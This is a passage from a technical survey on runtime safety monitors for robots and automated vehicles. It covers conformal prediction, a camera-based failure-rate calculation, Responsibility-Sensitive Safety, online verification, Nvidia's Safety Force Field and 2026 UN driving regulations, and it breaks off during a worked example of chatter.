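*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter that narrows its prediction by inferring a person's type and goal. In the paper's example, an automated vehicle meets someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Along one axis, the pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s either way, and the rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The filter guards against both types while both remain plausible, and drops a type when its probability falls below 20%. It also accounts for later observations narrowing the possibilities further, so it can intervene less from the start.

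A wrong guess is dangerous because the person may move much farther than the filter allowed for. If the filter rules out the Segway and the person is riding one, they may travel 8 m in a second instead of 2 m. Hu also trained a simulated opponent to confuse the vehicle. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the probabilities nearly even, so the filter could not identify its type in time.

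A designer can test such a filter by simulating many encounters from random starting states inside the claimed safety envelope. If 10,000 independent runs produce no collision, the probability of a collision is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence, provided that real encounters resemble the simulated ones. Hu's contribution is to restrict both the test and the filter's use to regions where the inference is expected to be reliable. In simulation, this approach certified a considerably larger envelope than a test that did not account for the quality of the inference.

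*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes the longest time a robot could need to learn a person's true intention. The robot can guard against every intention on its list until that time has passed, then commit to the one it has inferred. This still fails if the true intention isn't on the list.

### Conformal prediction

All these methods depend on a model of why people move as they do. Conformal prediction doesn't need one. It takes any forecasting program, including a neural network, and uses the program's past errors to draw a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to robots among pedestrians. The calculation for one moment in the future, say 0.4 s ahead, goes as follows:

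1. Set aside k recordings of people that the forecasting program has not been trained on. These are the calibration data.
2. For each recording, forecast the person's position and measure how far it is from the true one.
3. Sort the k errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable probability of a miss, δ, and calculate p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. Take the p-th smallest error as the radius of the region around every new forecast.

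Suppose there are 19 recordings, with errors of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 27 and 41 cm. For a 10% probability of a miss, p = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 27 cm, so the monitor draws a circle with a 27 cm radius around each new forecast.

The justification comes from ranking the errors. The next error brings the total to 20. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds 27 cm only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This holds regardless of how the errors are distributed or how good the forecasts are, but bad forecasts lead to large circles.

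A lower probability of a miss requires more recordings. The 19 recordings are not enough for 1%, because p would be 20 and there is no 20th error. The designer needs at least 99 recordings for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. The probability is also an average over all cases. If one worker in twenty runs and the rest walk, the region could miss every runner and still meet the 10% target.

The region should hold at every time step of a path, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted miss probability by the number of steps. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step is allowed only 0.25%, which makes the regions larger. In their first test, with three simulated pedestrians, 498 of 500 sets of paths stayed inside their regions throughout. In the second, a simulated car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke its distance rule in 1 of 100 runs, where 5 were permitted.

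The second test departs slightly from the theory. To keep the planning problem solvable, Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest of several calculated radii and let the car break the distance constraint at a penalty. Freezing also returned in this test. When the planner had to find a complete 30-second plan at the start, the regions grew so large that no plan existed. The planner worked only because it planned five seconds ahead and kept replanning.

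### When people react to the robot

The rank argument requires that the new case and the calibration data be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Recordings from one factory may not meet this condition in another, where people work faster or carry loads. The robot can also break the condition by changing how people move. For example, a pedestrian who steps in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements have no such effect.

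Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, notes that calibration can itself cause this shift. Once the robot has learned how uncertain its forecasts are, it drives differently, people respond, and the forecast errors measured earlier no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that the effect can be severe. In their simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the forecasting program was deliberately built to ignore the car. The predicted regions were supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of cases, but did so in almost none when the calibration data came from before the car changed its behaviour. The guarantee no longer held, though these misses did not necessarily mean collisions, because the pedestrian was keeping clear of the car.

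To fix this, they start with a very large region and shrink it in rounds. In each round, the car drives many times with its current plan and the program recalibrates. Before the car adopts a new plan, the program enlarges the region by the most the new plan could change the pedestrian's path. The region settled at a radius of about 0.78 m, compared with 0.54 m for the outdated one, and met the 90% target throughout. However, to calculate the enlargement, the designer must know how strongly people can react to the car, which for real pedestrians is another assumption about behaviour.

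Other methods recalibrate continuously while the robot runs. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) object that a related approach limits only the average violation over time. An average of 1% over an hour would allow 36 seconds of continuous violation. Their method adds a safety margin to a control barrier function, and the margin grows when a person's behaviour is harder to predict. This limits the risk in each control step, which is stricter, but the risks of successive steps still add up.

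### A camera system with a failure rate

A miss probability of 5% or 10% is far too high for a factory. Safety engineers work with PFH_D, the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Safety functions on robots that work with people commonly have to reach level d, which requires a PFH_D below 10⁻⁶, or less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers usually derive PFH_D from the failure rates of components such as sensors and relays.

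*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces SARA shield's worst-case prediction of human movement with a learned one, and uses cameras instead of laboratory motion tracking. One neural network locates 13 body joints in images from two cameras, and the program combines the two views to calculate the joints' positions in space. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction for each joint.

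The conformal step works as in the example, except that the program divides each error by the network's estimated uncertainty before sorting. A new region is therefore larger when that uncertainty is higher, for instance because something partly hides an arm. The regions were calibrated to contain each joint at each time step with a probability of 99.99%.

Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. They trained the system on five people, calibrated it on half of a sixth person's recordings and tested it on a seventh. The median region had a volume of 0.090 m³, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 m³ for the worst-case model at 2 m/s. Spheres with these volumes would have radii of about 28 cm and 55 cm. The joints left their regions in 0.016% of cases, slightly more than the intended 0.01%.

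### How the failure rate was calculated

A dangerous failure here means that the robot touches the person although the shield had approved the movement. This can happen only if the prediction has failed, so Thumm and colleagues multiply three numbers:

PFH_D ≤ (checks per hour) × (probability that a prediction fails) × (probability that a failed prediction leads to contact)

The shield makes a check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 an hour. A prediction fails if any joint leaves its predicted region at any time step, and 436 predictions in the test recordings failed. Consecutive predictions cover almost the same movement, so Thumm and colleagues treated them as a much smaller number of independent samples. From these, they calculated an upper limit of 1.3% for the probability of failure.

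For the last number, they replayed the failed predictions in a simulation, placing the person at random within 10 m of an arm that was moving objects. In 265 billion placements, the arm touched the person four times. Four contacts might be a lucky result, so the calculation uses an upper limit of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per placement, equivalent to between 21 and 22 contacts. The product is

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

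Both upper limits hold together with 99.999% confidence. Thumm and colleagues ran the same calculation for other kinds of prediction.

| Prediction | Median volume | Volume exceeded by 5% of regions | Simulated contacts | Upper limit on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, calibrated for each joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
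| Learned, calibrated for the whole movement at once | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Without calibration, the limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 62 hours, so the conformal step matters. The worst-case model had a limit almost six times lower than the version with the small regions, which is less safe but leaves the robot more room to work. Calibrating for the whole movement gave the lowest limit, but its largest regions were about twice the size of the worst-case ones.

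### How far the figure can be trusted

The result is only 5% below the 10⁻⁶ threshold, and it depends on how the simulation placed the person, who was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, it would exceed the threshold at 2.5 minutes per hour and be far above it for a worker who shares a table with the robot all day.

The 265 billion placements also provide less evidence than that many independent trials would, because they all reuse the same few hundred failed predictions from one test subject. The 99.999% confidence accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for the possibility that another person moves differently. Thumm and colleagues also excluded all movements faster than 2 m/s from the test, because these violate the worst-case model's assumption. A sudden fast reach is probably among the hardest movements for a network to predict.

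The system has a detector for unusual inputs, which should help with unfamiliar people and situations. When the detector rejects a camera image, the system reuses its earlier prediction. Reusing predictions reduced interruptions by 24%, but the conformal guarantee does not cover them. In the test, the detector removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions.

In tests with a physical robot arm and a depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but Thumm and colleagues do not report the number of trials. The computation took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the 40 milliseconds between images, and they leave guaranteed computing times to future work. They also state that the PFH_D figure is necessary but not sufficient for level d. The standard also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and their system has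 no redundant hardware.

### People the sensors cannot see

A forecasting program predicts a person's next step from their recorded movement, so it cannot forecast someone it has not yet tracked, such as a person standing behind a shelf. Hidden people are a problem for the camera system too, because it assumes that exactly one person is always present. If that person disappears from view, the system uses its last prediction, which extends only 0.4 s ahead. It also does not account for a second person walking in.

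Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to handle missing information of this kind. A probabilistic monitor tracks how likely each possible state is. A worst-case monitor keeps the set of all states that its observations have not ruled out. For hidden people, that set includes someone standing at any spot the sensors can't see.

In every control cycle, the monitor updates the area where an unseen person could be. It removes the places that the sensors now show to be empty and expands the rest at walking speed. The area has to expand because people, unlike the fixed obstacles around the exploring robot in an earlier section, can walk into space that was free a moment ago. If part of the floor drops out of view for half a second, someone walking at 1.6 m/s may be 0.8 m inside it.

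The machine must then be able to stop within space that is free now and will stay free until it has stopped. If the cart passes 1 m from the end of a shelf, a person hidden there could reach its path in 0.63 s. Ignoring reaction time, the cart can brake at 2 m/s² and stop in that time from 1.25 m/s, so that is its speed limit as it passes. At half the distance, the limit is 0.63 m/s. Driving down the middle of the aisle can therefore save more time than better brakes, and a ceiling camera that shows the space behind the shelf is empty would remove the limit.

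The limit is safe only if people move no faster than the assumed walking speed. Someone running out at 3 m/s would reach the cart's path in 0.33 s, so the cart would have to pass at no more than 0.67 m/s. A probabilistic monitor could allow higher speeds if people rarely step out at that spot, but its designer would need a lot of data to show that they rarely do. Even after 1,000 passes without anyone stepping out, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 330, at 95% confidence.

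## How do automated vehicles limit their own actions in traffic?

A robot arm's monitor can assume the worst about how people will move, because the arm stops within a few tenths of a second and does little harm once stopped. A car has neither advantage. Suppose two cars, each travelling at 20 m/s, approach each other on a two-lane road and would pass 1.5 m apart. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² crosses that gap in 0.87 s, while the cars come 35 m closer together. Braking does not rule out a collision, because the other driver can still hit a stopped car. If a monitor had to allow for every such swerve, its safety envelope would exclude every state with an oncoming car nearby.

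*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle of a motorway with other cars on every side. The car cannot stop all of them from driving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would prevent it from driving at all. Monitors for road vehicles therefore assume that other people behave reasonably. They are designed to keep the car from causing a crash, though someone else may still cause one.

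### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance systems. They named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the "duty of care" from tort law into formulas. The law expects people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, but leaves open what that means for a car 30 m behind another one. RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

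- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes driving rules that allow a proof of safety, because road tests take too long. It estimates that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing by test drives that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the driving software.

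The rules also have to leave the car able to drive. A car that never made anyone else adjust their speed could change lanes only into very long gaps, and in dense traffic it would block the road.

### The following distance

Suppose a car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone reasonably would, and the rear car is still speeding up when this happens. The rear car responds after a time ρ and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, a the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r its braking, and b_f the hardest braking of the front car. The safe distance is

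d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m, so the rear car must start at least 40.4 m behind.

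Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

The assumed braking rates matter a great deal. The last column of the table shows how many cars could pass along one lane in an hour, after adding 4.5 m for the length of each car.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance | Gap in time | Cars per hour |
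|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s | 2,700 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.0 m | 1.4 s | 2,300 |
| 6 m/s² | unlimited | 47.0 m | 2.4 s | 1,400 |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 65.4 m | 3.3 s | 1,000 |

With unlimited braking, the rear car has to treat the car in front as if it were already standing still.

RSS lets the rear car drive freely while the distance is safe. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The only restriction on the front car is that it must not brake harder than b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response, and it serves as the fallback. The induction from the second section proves that the rear car never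 hits the front car. Each time the distance becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response, which ends either with a safe distance or with the rear car at rest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked its model of movement along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about machines with continuous motion. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the verified model, which can be used to test simulated cars.

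### Many cars at once

As an earlier section explained, an exact envelope is impractical to compute for more than about six variables, and traffic quickly exceeds that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count six variables for every other vehicle: its position, speed and acceleration, each measured along and across the road. With only ten steps per variable, one other car has a million possible states, and two together have a trillion.

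RSS avoids this by treating each other car separately. It calculates a limit on how fast the automated car may accelerate for each one, then applies the strictest. This works only because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front. RSS therefore requires nothing of the front car as long as the driver behind responds properly. If a tailgater fails to brake, the front car must get out of the way, but only if it can do so within the limits for all the other cars.

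### Cut-ins, junctions and hidden cars

Cars in neighbouring lanes are often side by side, so a rule based only on following distance would make overtaking impossible. RSS therefore adds a safe sideways distance, which is the room the cars need to stop drifting towards each other. A car that drifts at 1 m/s, responds after 0.5 s and then slows its drift by 1 m/s² covers 1 m sideways. The full formula adds a little for cars that drift faster during the response time. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both along and across the road. The proper response is then to brake in whichever direction became unsafe last.

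Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs the 22 m gap given in the table. Another car at the same speed moves into its lane 15 m ahead. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the other driver should have stopped moving over. If they continue, the automated car must brake or move aside if this avoids a collision without endangering anyone else. Usually it drops back until the gap is long enough. But if the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as they are in the lane, the automated car hits their car at about 6 m/s. Under RSS, the other driver is responsible for this crash.

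At a junction, a car with right of way may drive normally as long as the other cars can still stop before they enter its path. Even on a green light, it has to brake for anyone already in the junction, such as a car stuck there on red, if it has the distance to do so.

Drivers also have to make assumptions about what they can't see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² and so needs 45 m to stop. Because the car in front might be hiding a stationary one, the follower would always have to stay 45 m behind to be safe, which is farther than people keep on a normal motorway. RSS lets the follower assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance too. If that driver swerves around the stationary car at the last moment, the follower may run into it. The follower has broken no rule and the driver who swerved wasn't part of the collision,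 so under RSS there may be nobody clearly responsible.

### Who should choose the numbers?

The formula uses a braking rate for each car. A manufacturer can measure how hard its own car brakes on dry, wet and icy roads, but it has to assume how hard the driver in front will brake, and the proof doesn't determine what value to assume. If the automated car keeps a 22 m gap because it expects the driver in front to brake at no more than 8 m/s², and that driver brakes at 10 m/s², the automated car can hit the car in front at up to 7.7 m/s.

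Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. If manufacturers chose them, they would have an incentive to assume gentler braking by the car in front, since their cars could then follow more closely and hold their place in dense traffic. Overly cautious values are also a problem, because other drivers will move into the longer gap, and each one will make the distance unsafe again.

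*Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* (Leung, 2024) describes how a program can also learn such limits from recordings of how people act around one another, assuming that drivers mostly choose actions that keep them safe. The limits are then based on evidence about a particular place rather than a committee's guess. However, recordings contain few emergencies, so they provide the least data on the situations where the limits matter most.

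IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a developer's safety model has to take into account in a set of traffic scenarios. When one car follows another, for instance, a developer using RSS has to state how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides from the working group, raises the question of whether a model should expect people to jump sideways into the road suddenly, or only what experience makes foreseeable.

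IEEE 2846 makes each company's assumptions visible, so an assessor can ask why one company assumes 8 m/s² and another 10. But according to the IEEE working group, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and complying with it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives methods for finding and validating the assumed values, and the group has since completed an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a-2025.

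### Checking every plan against legal behaviour

RSS prescribes one response for each kind of situation. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, where SARA shield was also developed, instead have the car search for a way out of each situation as it arises. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the car must not cause an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their monitor checks the plans of an ordinary motion planner and, like SARA shield, keeps a verified failsafe trajectory in reserve for every plan it approves. But its reachable sets contain only the places where other road users could legally be, and the failsafe trajectory can branch off from the planned path, as long as it leads to a safe state without touching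 those sets.

Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules shrinks the reachable sets. Suppose the car needs 3 s to turn left across the oncoming lane, and an oncoming car is 55 m away, travelling at the speed limit of 14 m/s. If its driver keeps to the limit, they cover at most 42 m in that time, so the turn is safe. If they might accelerate at 4 m/s², they could cover 60 m, and the monitor would have to block the turn.

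The failsafe trajectory changes during a turn across oncoming traffic. Before the car enters the oncoming lane, it can stop. Halfway across, stopping would leave it in the other driver's path, so the safe option is to finish the turn. The monitor must therefore verify the whole crossing before the car passes the last point where it can stop short of the oncoming lane.

The monitor also has to detect when somebody isn't following the rules. If the oncoming driver is already doing 19 m/s, they will cover 57 m in 3 s. A monitor that capped the driver's predicted speed at the limit would approve the turn, and the cars would collide. To avoid this, the monitor can start its prediction from the measured speed and stop applying a rule to anyone who has visibly broken it. A driver who breaks a rule only after the car has committed to a maneuver is still a danger.

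Pek lists three reasons why earlier methods weren't ready to run in a car. They were too slow for planners that make 20 or more new plans a second, they couldn't rule out that the car would cause a collision later, and many had no alternative plan when they found a danger. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes an earlier design that already allowed for measurement errors and disturbances to the car's own motion.

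Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their monitor in simulation on critical city scenes recorded in real traffic. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the university's own account, reports that the monitor prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive worse. The last result is the most useful, because a monitor that accounted for illegal behaviour by other road users would have kept interrupting the planner. But people in a recording can't react to the simulated car, for example by hesitating when it edges forward, so the test provides little evidence of how real drivers would respond.

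*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out how close online verification is to RSS. Both ignore behaviour for which only the other road user would be to blame. They differ mainly in computing effort and flexibility. RSS needs only a few formulas for each other car, while online verification has to compute sets and search for trajectories many times a second, but can find a safe trajectory that no fixed response would provide.

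### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

The chip maker Nvidia published a third approach. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) give every road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while holding a steady course. The car's claimed set is the stretch of road it could occupy at each moment if it brakes at least that firmly but no harder than is physically possible. Road users must start their safety procedures before their claimed sets overlap, or do something else that reduces the conflict at least as well.

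Many of the RSS rules follow from that last option without being stated explicitly. When one car follows another, braking by the front car would only increase the danger, so only the rear car has to brake. When two cars meet head-on, both have to brake. If a car cuts in and there is room, the driver behind may swerve instead of braking.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with braking of 4 and 8 m/s², the claimed sets meet when the cars are 25 m apart. RSS requires 40.4 m, entirely because it includes a response time of half a second. Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time out of the basic rule and expect each manufacturer to add a margin for its own system, so a car with a slow computer has to start braking earlier to behave the same way on the road.

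The Safety Force Field considers movement along and across the road together. Nistér and colleagues argue that this is necessary in traffic jams, where drivers must push diagonally into a lane before they are clear of the next car in either direction. A model that requires a safe distance in at least one direction would forbid this. The criticism seems fair for the basic RSS rules, although the distances are small at walking pace.

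Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses Nvidia of imitating Mobileye's RSS model in its Safety Force Field. The two models are both based on the principle that a car should be able to brake in time if everyone else behaves within stated limits. Leung arranges such models by their assumptions about other people. The Safety Force Field covers only some possible behaviours, such as hard braking, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can guard against every strategy another driver might follow.

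### Pedestrians

The assumptions are hardest to defend for pedestrians, who have no protection in a crash and may be young children. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing on a residential street. They assume that the person might start walking in any direction, accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, and then slow down at the same rate. The person would move 0.5 m, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the person's starting position.

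The circle is large enough only if the pedestrian notices the car and slows down after half a second. A person who doesn't notice it and keeps the same acceleration covers 1 m in one second, while a car at 8 m/s that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 1.8 s to stop. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, but its formula and parameters give about 5 m.

RSS requires less caution from a car where pedestrians have to wait. Suppose someone stands at a crossing with a red light, and a car approaches on green at 14 m/s (50 km/h). RSS lets the car proceed on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement, so it needn't slow down. If they step out 30 m ahead, the car has room to stop and must do so. If they step out 15 m ahead, the car hits them at about 10 m/s even if it brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, but under RSS the car isn't responsible.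 To be able to stop within 15 m, the car would have to approach at no more than 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) whenever somebody was waiting there.

RSS similarly lets a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out. The method in the previous section allowed for someone walking out from any hidden spot, and that person could reach the path of a vehicle 1 m away in 0.63 s. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car passing that close to a row of parked cars would have to drive at less than 0.8 m/s. Traffic couldn't function at that speed, so a monitor for road traffic has to make some assumption about what hidden people will do. It could still assume less than RSS does, for example by limiting the car to 20 or 30 km/h beside parked cars near a school.

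Nistér and colleagues are more cautious here. Their theory can treat an inattentive pedestrian as someone who may run in any direction at top speed. They also describe an additional check for slow zones, which doesn't assume that pedestrians will see the car before they are in its path. Both the Safety Force Field and RSS let a manufacturer choose cautious values, so a pedestrian's protection depends more on the values chosen than on the model.

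### Is it enough not to be at fault?

Each of these monitors can follow all its rules and still let the car kill someone. Critics can reasonably object that a safety device should prevent injuries, whoever is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can promise this on a road shared with human drivers. They also prove that no collisions would happen if everyone followed RSS. The proof supports the consistency of the rules, but its assumption that everyone follows them excludes drunk drivers, who are a large part of the reason for having safety devices.

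Their stronger reply is the fifth rule, which requires the car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can. This covers many red-light runners and careless lane changes. However, the formal version requires an evasive manoeuvre only if one would avoid the collision altogether. In the example with the pedestrian 15 m ahead, it doesn't require braking, because braking can't prevent the impact, even though it would reduce the speed from 14 to 10 m/s and so halve the energy. The Safety Force Field requires braking in every such conflict, regardless of who created it. A manufacturer using RSS would presumably have its cars brake as well, and one more rule could make this a requirement.

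Nistér and colleagues also object to building right of way into the monitor. To determine who has priority, a car must recognise traffic lights, signs and road markings, and may need a map. If the monitor mistakes a red light for green, it may assume that crossing traffic will stop. They argue that the monitor, like an emergency braking system, should not depend on reading traffic signs. In their design, a separate layer handles yielding, and the collision monitor ignores priority.

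This separation makes the monitor easier to verify, which was the main argument for the Simplex architecture in the first section. It also means that the monitor doesn't cover some dangers. Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that a car can drive into a junction and stop there while fully complying with the Safety Force Field, because standing still is always allowed. Crossing traffic then has to brake for it. Protection against this depends on the yielding layer, so that layer has to be verified too.

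Another difficulty is that the line between assertive and aggressive driving differs from place to place. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this line as a social matter and reads RSS as a set of obligations and permissions. It objects that RSS expresses its physics in equations but never puts its rules into a formal logic, so nobody can derive what the rules imply. It supplies such a logic, independent of the equations of motion. The logic could show whether two duties conflict, but not whether people in a given city would accept them.

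Not being responsible for crashes is therefore a useful minimum standard for a monitor to enforce. A car that is at fault in crashes under its own rules is clearly unfit for the road, and a manufacturer can test for that without predicting every kind of human error. But this standard is a poor definition of safe driving as a whole. The task controller can and should do more, for example by slowing down for children on the pavement even where the monitor would allow full speed. Only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether it does.

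### What regulators ask for in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, which are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Countries under a 1958 agreement, including Japan and the members of the European Union, recognise one another's approvals under a regulation that binds the countries that apply it. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A parallel text serves as a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, which each decide whether to put it into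 law.

The rules don't prescribe RSS or any other monitor. The draft covered systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including those that can ask a person to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that such a system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They do this with a safety case, which sets out their claims, arguments and evidence for an authority to review. The system must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and have a safe fallback, and manufacturers must monitor it after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies on this kind of assurance and contains no explicit performance metrics.

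So the manufacturer decides whether to expect braking of 8 or 10 m/s², contrary to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, although the authority can reject its choice. The comparison with a careful driver also covers more than blame. A careful driver lifts off the accelerator when a ball rolls into the street, before anyone has broken a rule. A safety case showing only that the manufacturer's car was never at fault would leave out this kind of caution.

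A 2026 proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows manufacturers to make the comparison by using a model of a reference driver, arguing from the system's behaviour, or combining approaches. It gives no preference to any of them, but manufacturers have to explain their choice and take account of national differences. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, though two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same following distance.

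European Union type-approval rules already require manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. China is drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will cover both cars that need a driver on standby and cars that don't. NHTSA (2026), the US federal road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the UN draft in January. Inside Global Tech reported that, as of May, the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems.

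## What should a machine do when its intended action is refused?

When a monitor refuses an action, it has to replace it with another within the same control cycle, because a moving machine doesn't stop by itself. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a monitor into a check, a fallback and an intervention mechanism, which determines when and how the fallback takes over. It notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the intervention mechanism. Many monitors simply apply the brakes, which works well for an empty cart in a hall but can injure people in other situations.

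### Four ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is to switch to the fallback, which the monitor has already verified. This requires no further calculation, but the change can be abrupt.

A monitor can instead search for the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe, as barrier filters and predictive filters do. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of search steps towards the nearest action it judges safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applies a similar idea to legged robots. Its filter simulates the planned footholds and looks for different ones only if it predicts a violation.

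A third option is to slow down along the planned path, as SARA shield does with robot arms. An arm that stays on its path won't hit a shelf that the path avoids. If each joint instead braked as fast as it could, some would stop before others and the gripper would swing off course. However, an arm that only slows down can't move aside for someone walking into its path.

The machine can also hand control to a person, but the person may take seconds to respond. Drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to an accident analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) published. A car at 20 m/s covers 40 to 60 m in that time, so the machine has to keep itself safe until the person is ready. A person is more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped machine may move again.

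### Chatter and deadlock

Chatter, the rapid alternation between two commands mentioned in the first section, can arise even in a simple task. Suppose the cart from earlier sections follows a person walking away at 1 m/s, and its task controller always proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². The monitor allows for the person stopping at any moment, and brakes at the full 2 m/s² whenever it refuses an action.

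When the cart is 42.5 cm behind the person and moving at 0.9 m/s, the monitor allows two cycles of acceleration, which bring the cart to 1.1 m/s. If the person stopped, a third cycle of acceleration could leave the cart 31 cm away, and it would need 36 cm to stop. The monitor therefore brakes for one cycle. This returns the cart to 0.9 m/s and 42.5 cm behind the person, and the pattern repeats every 0.3 s while the person keeps walking.

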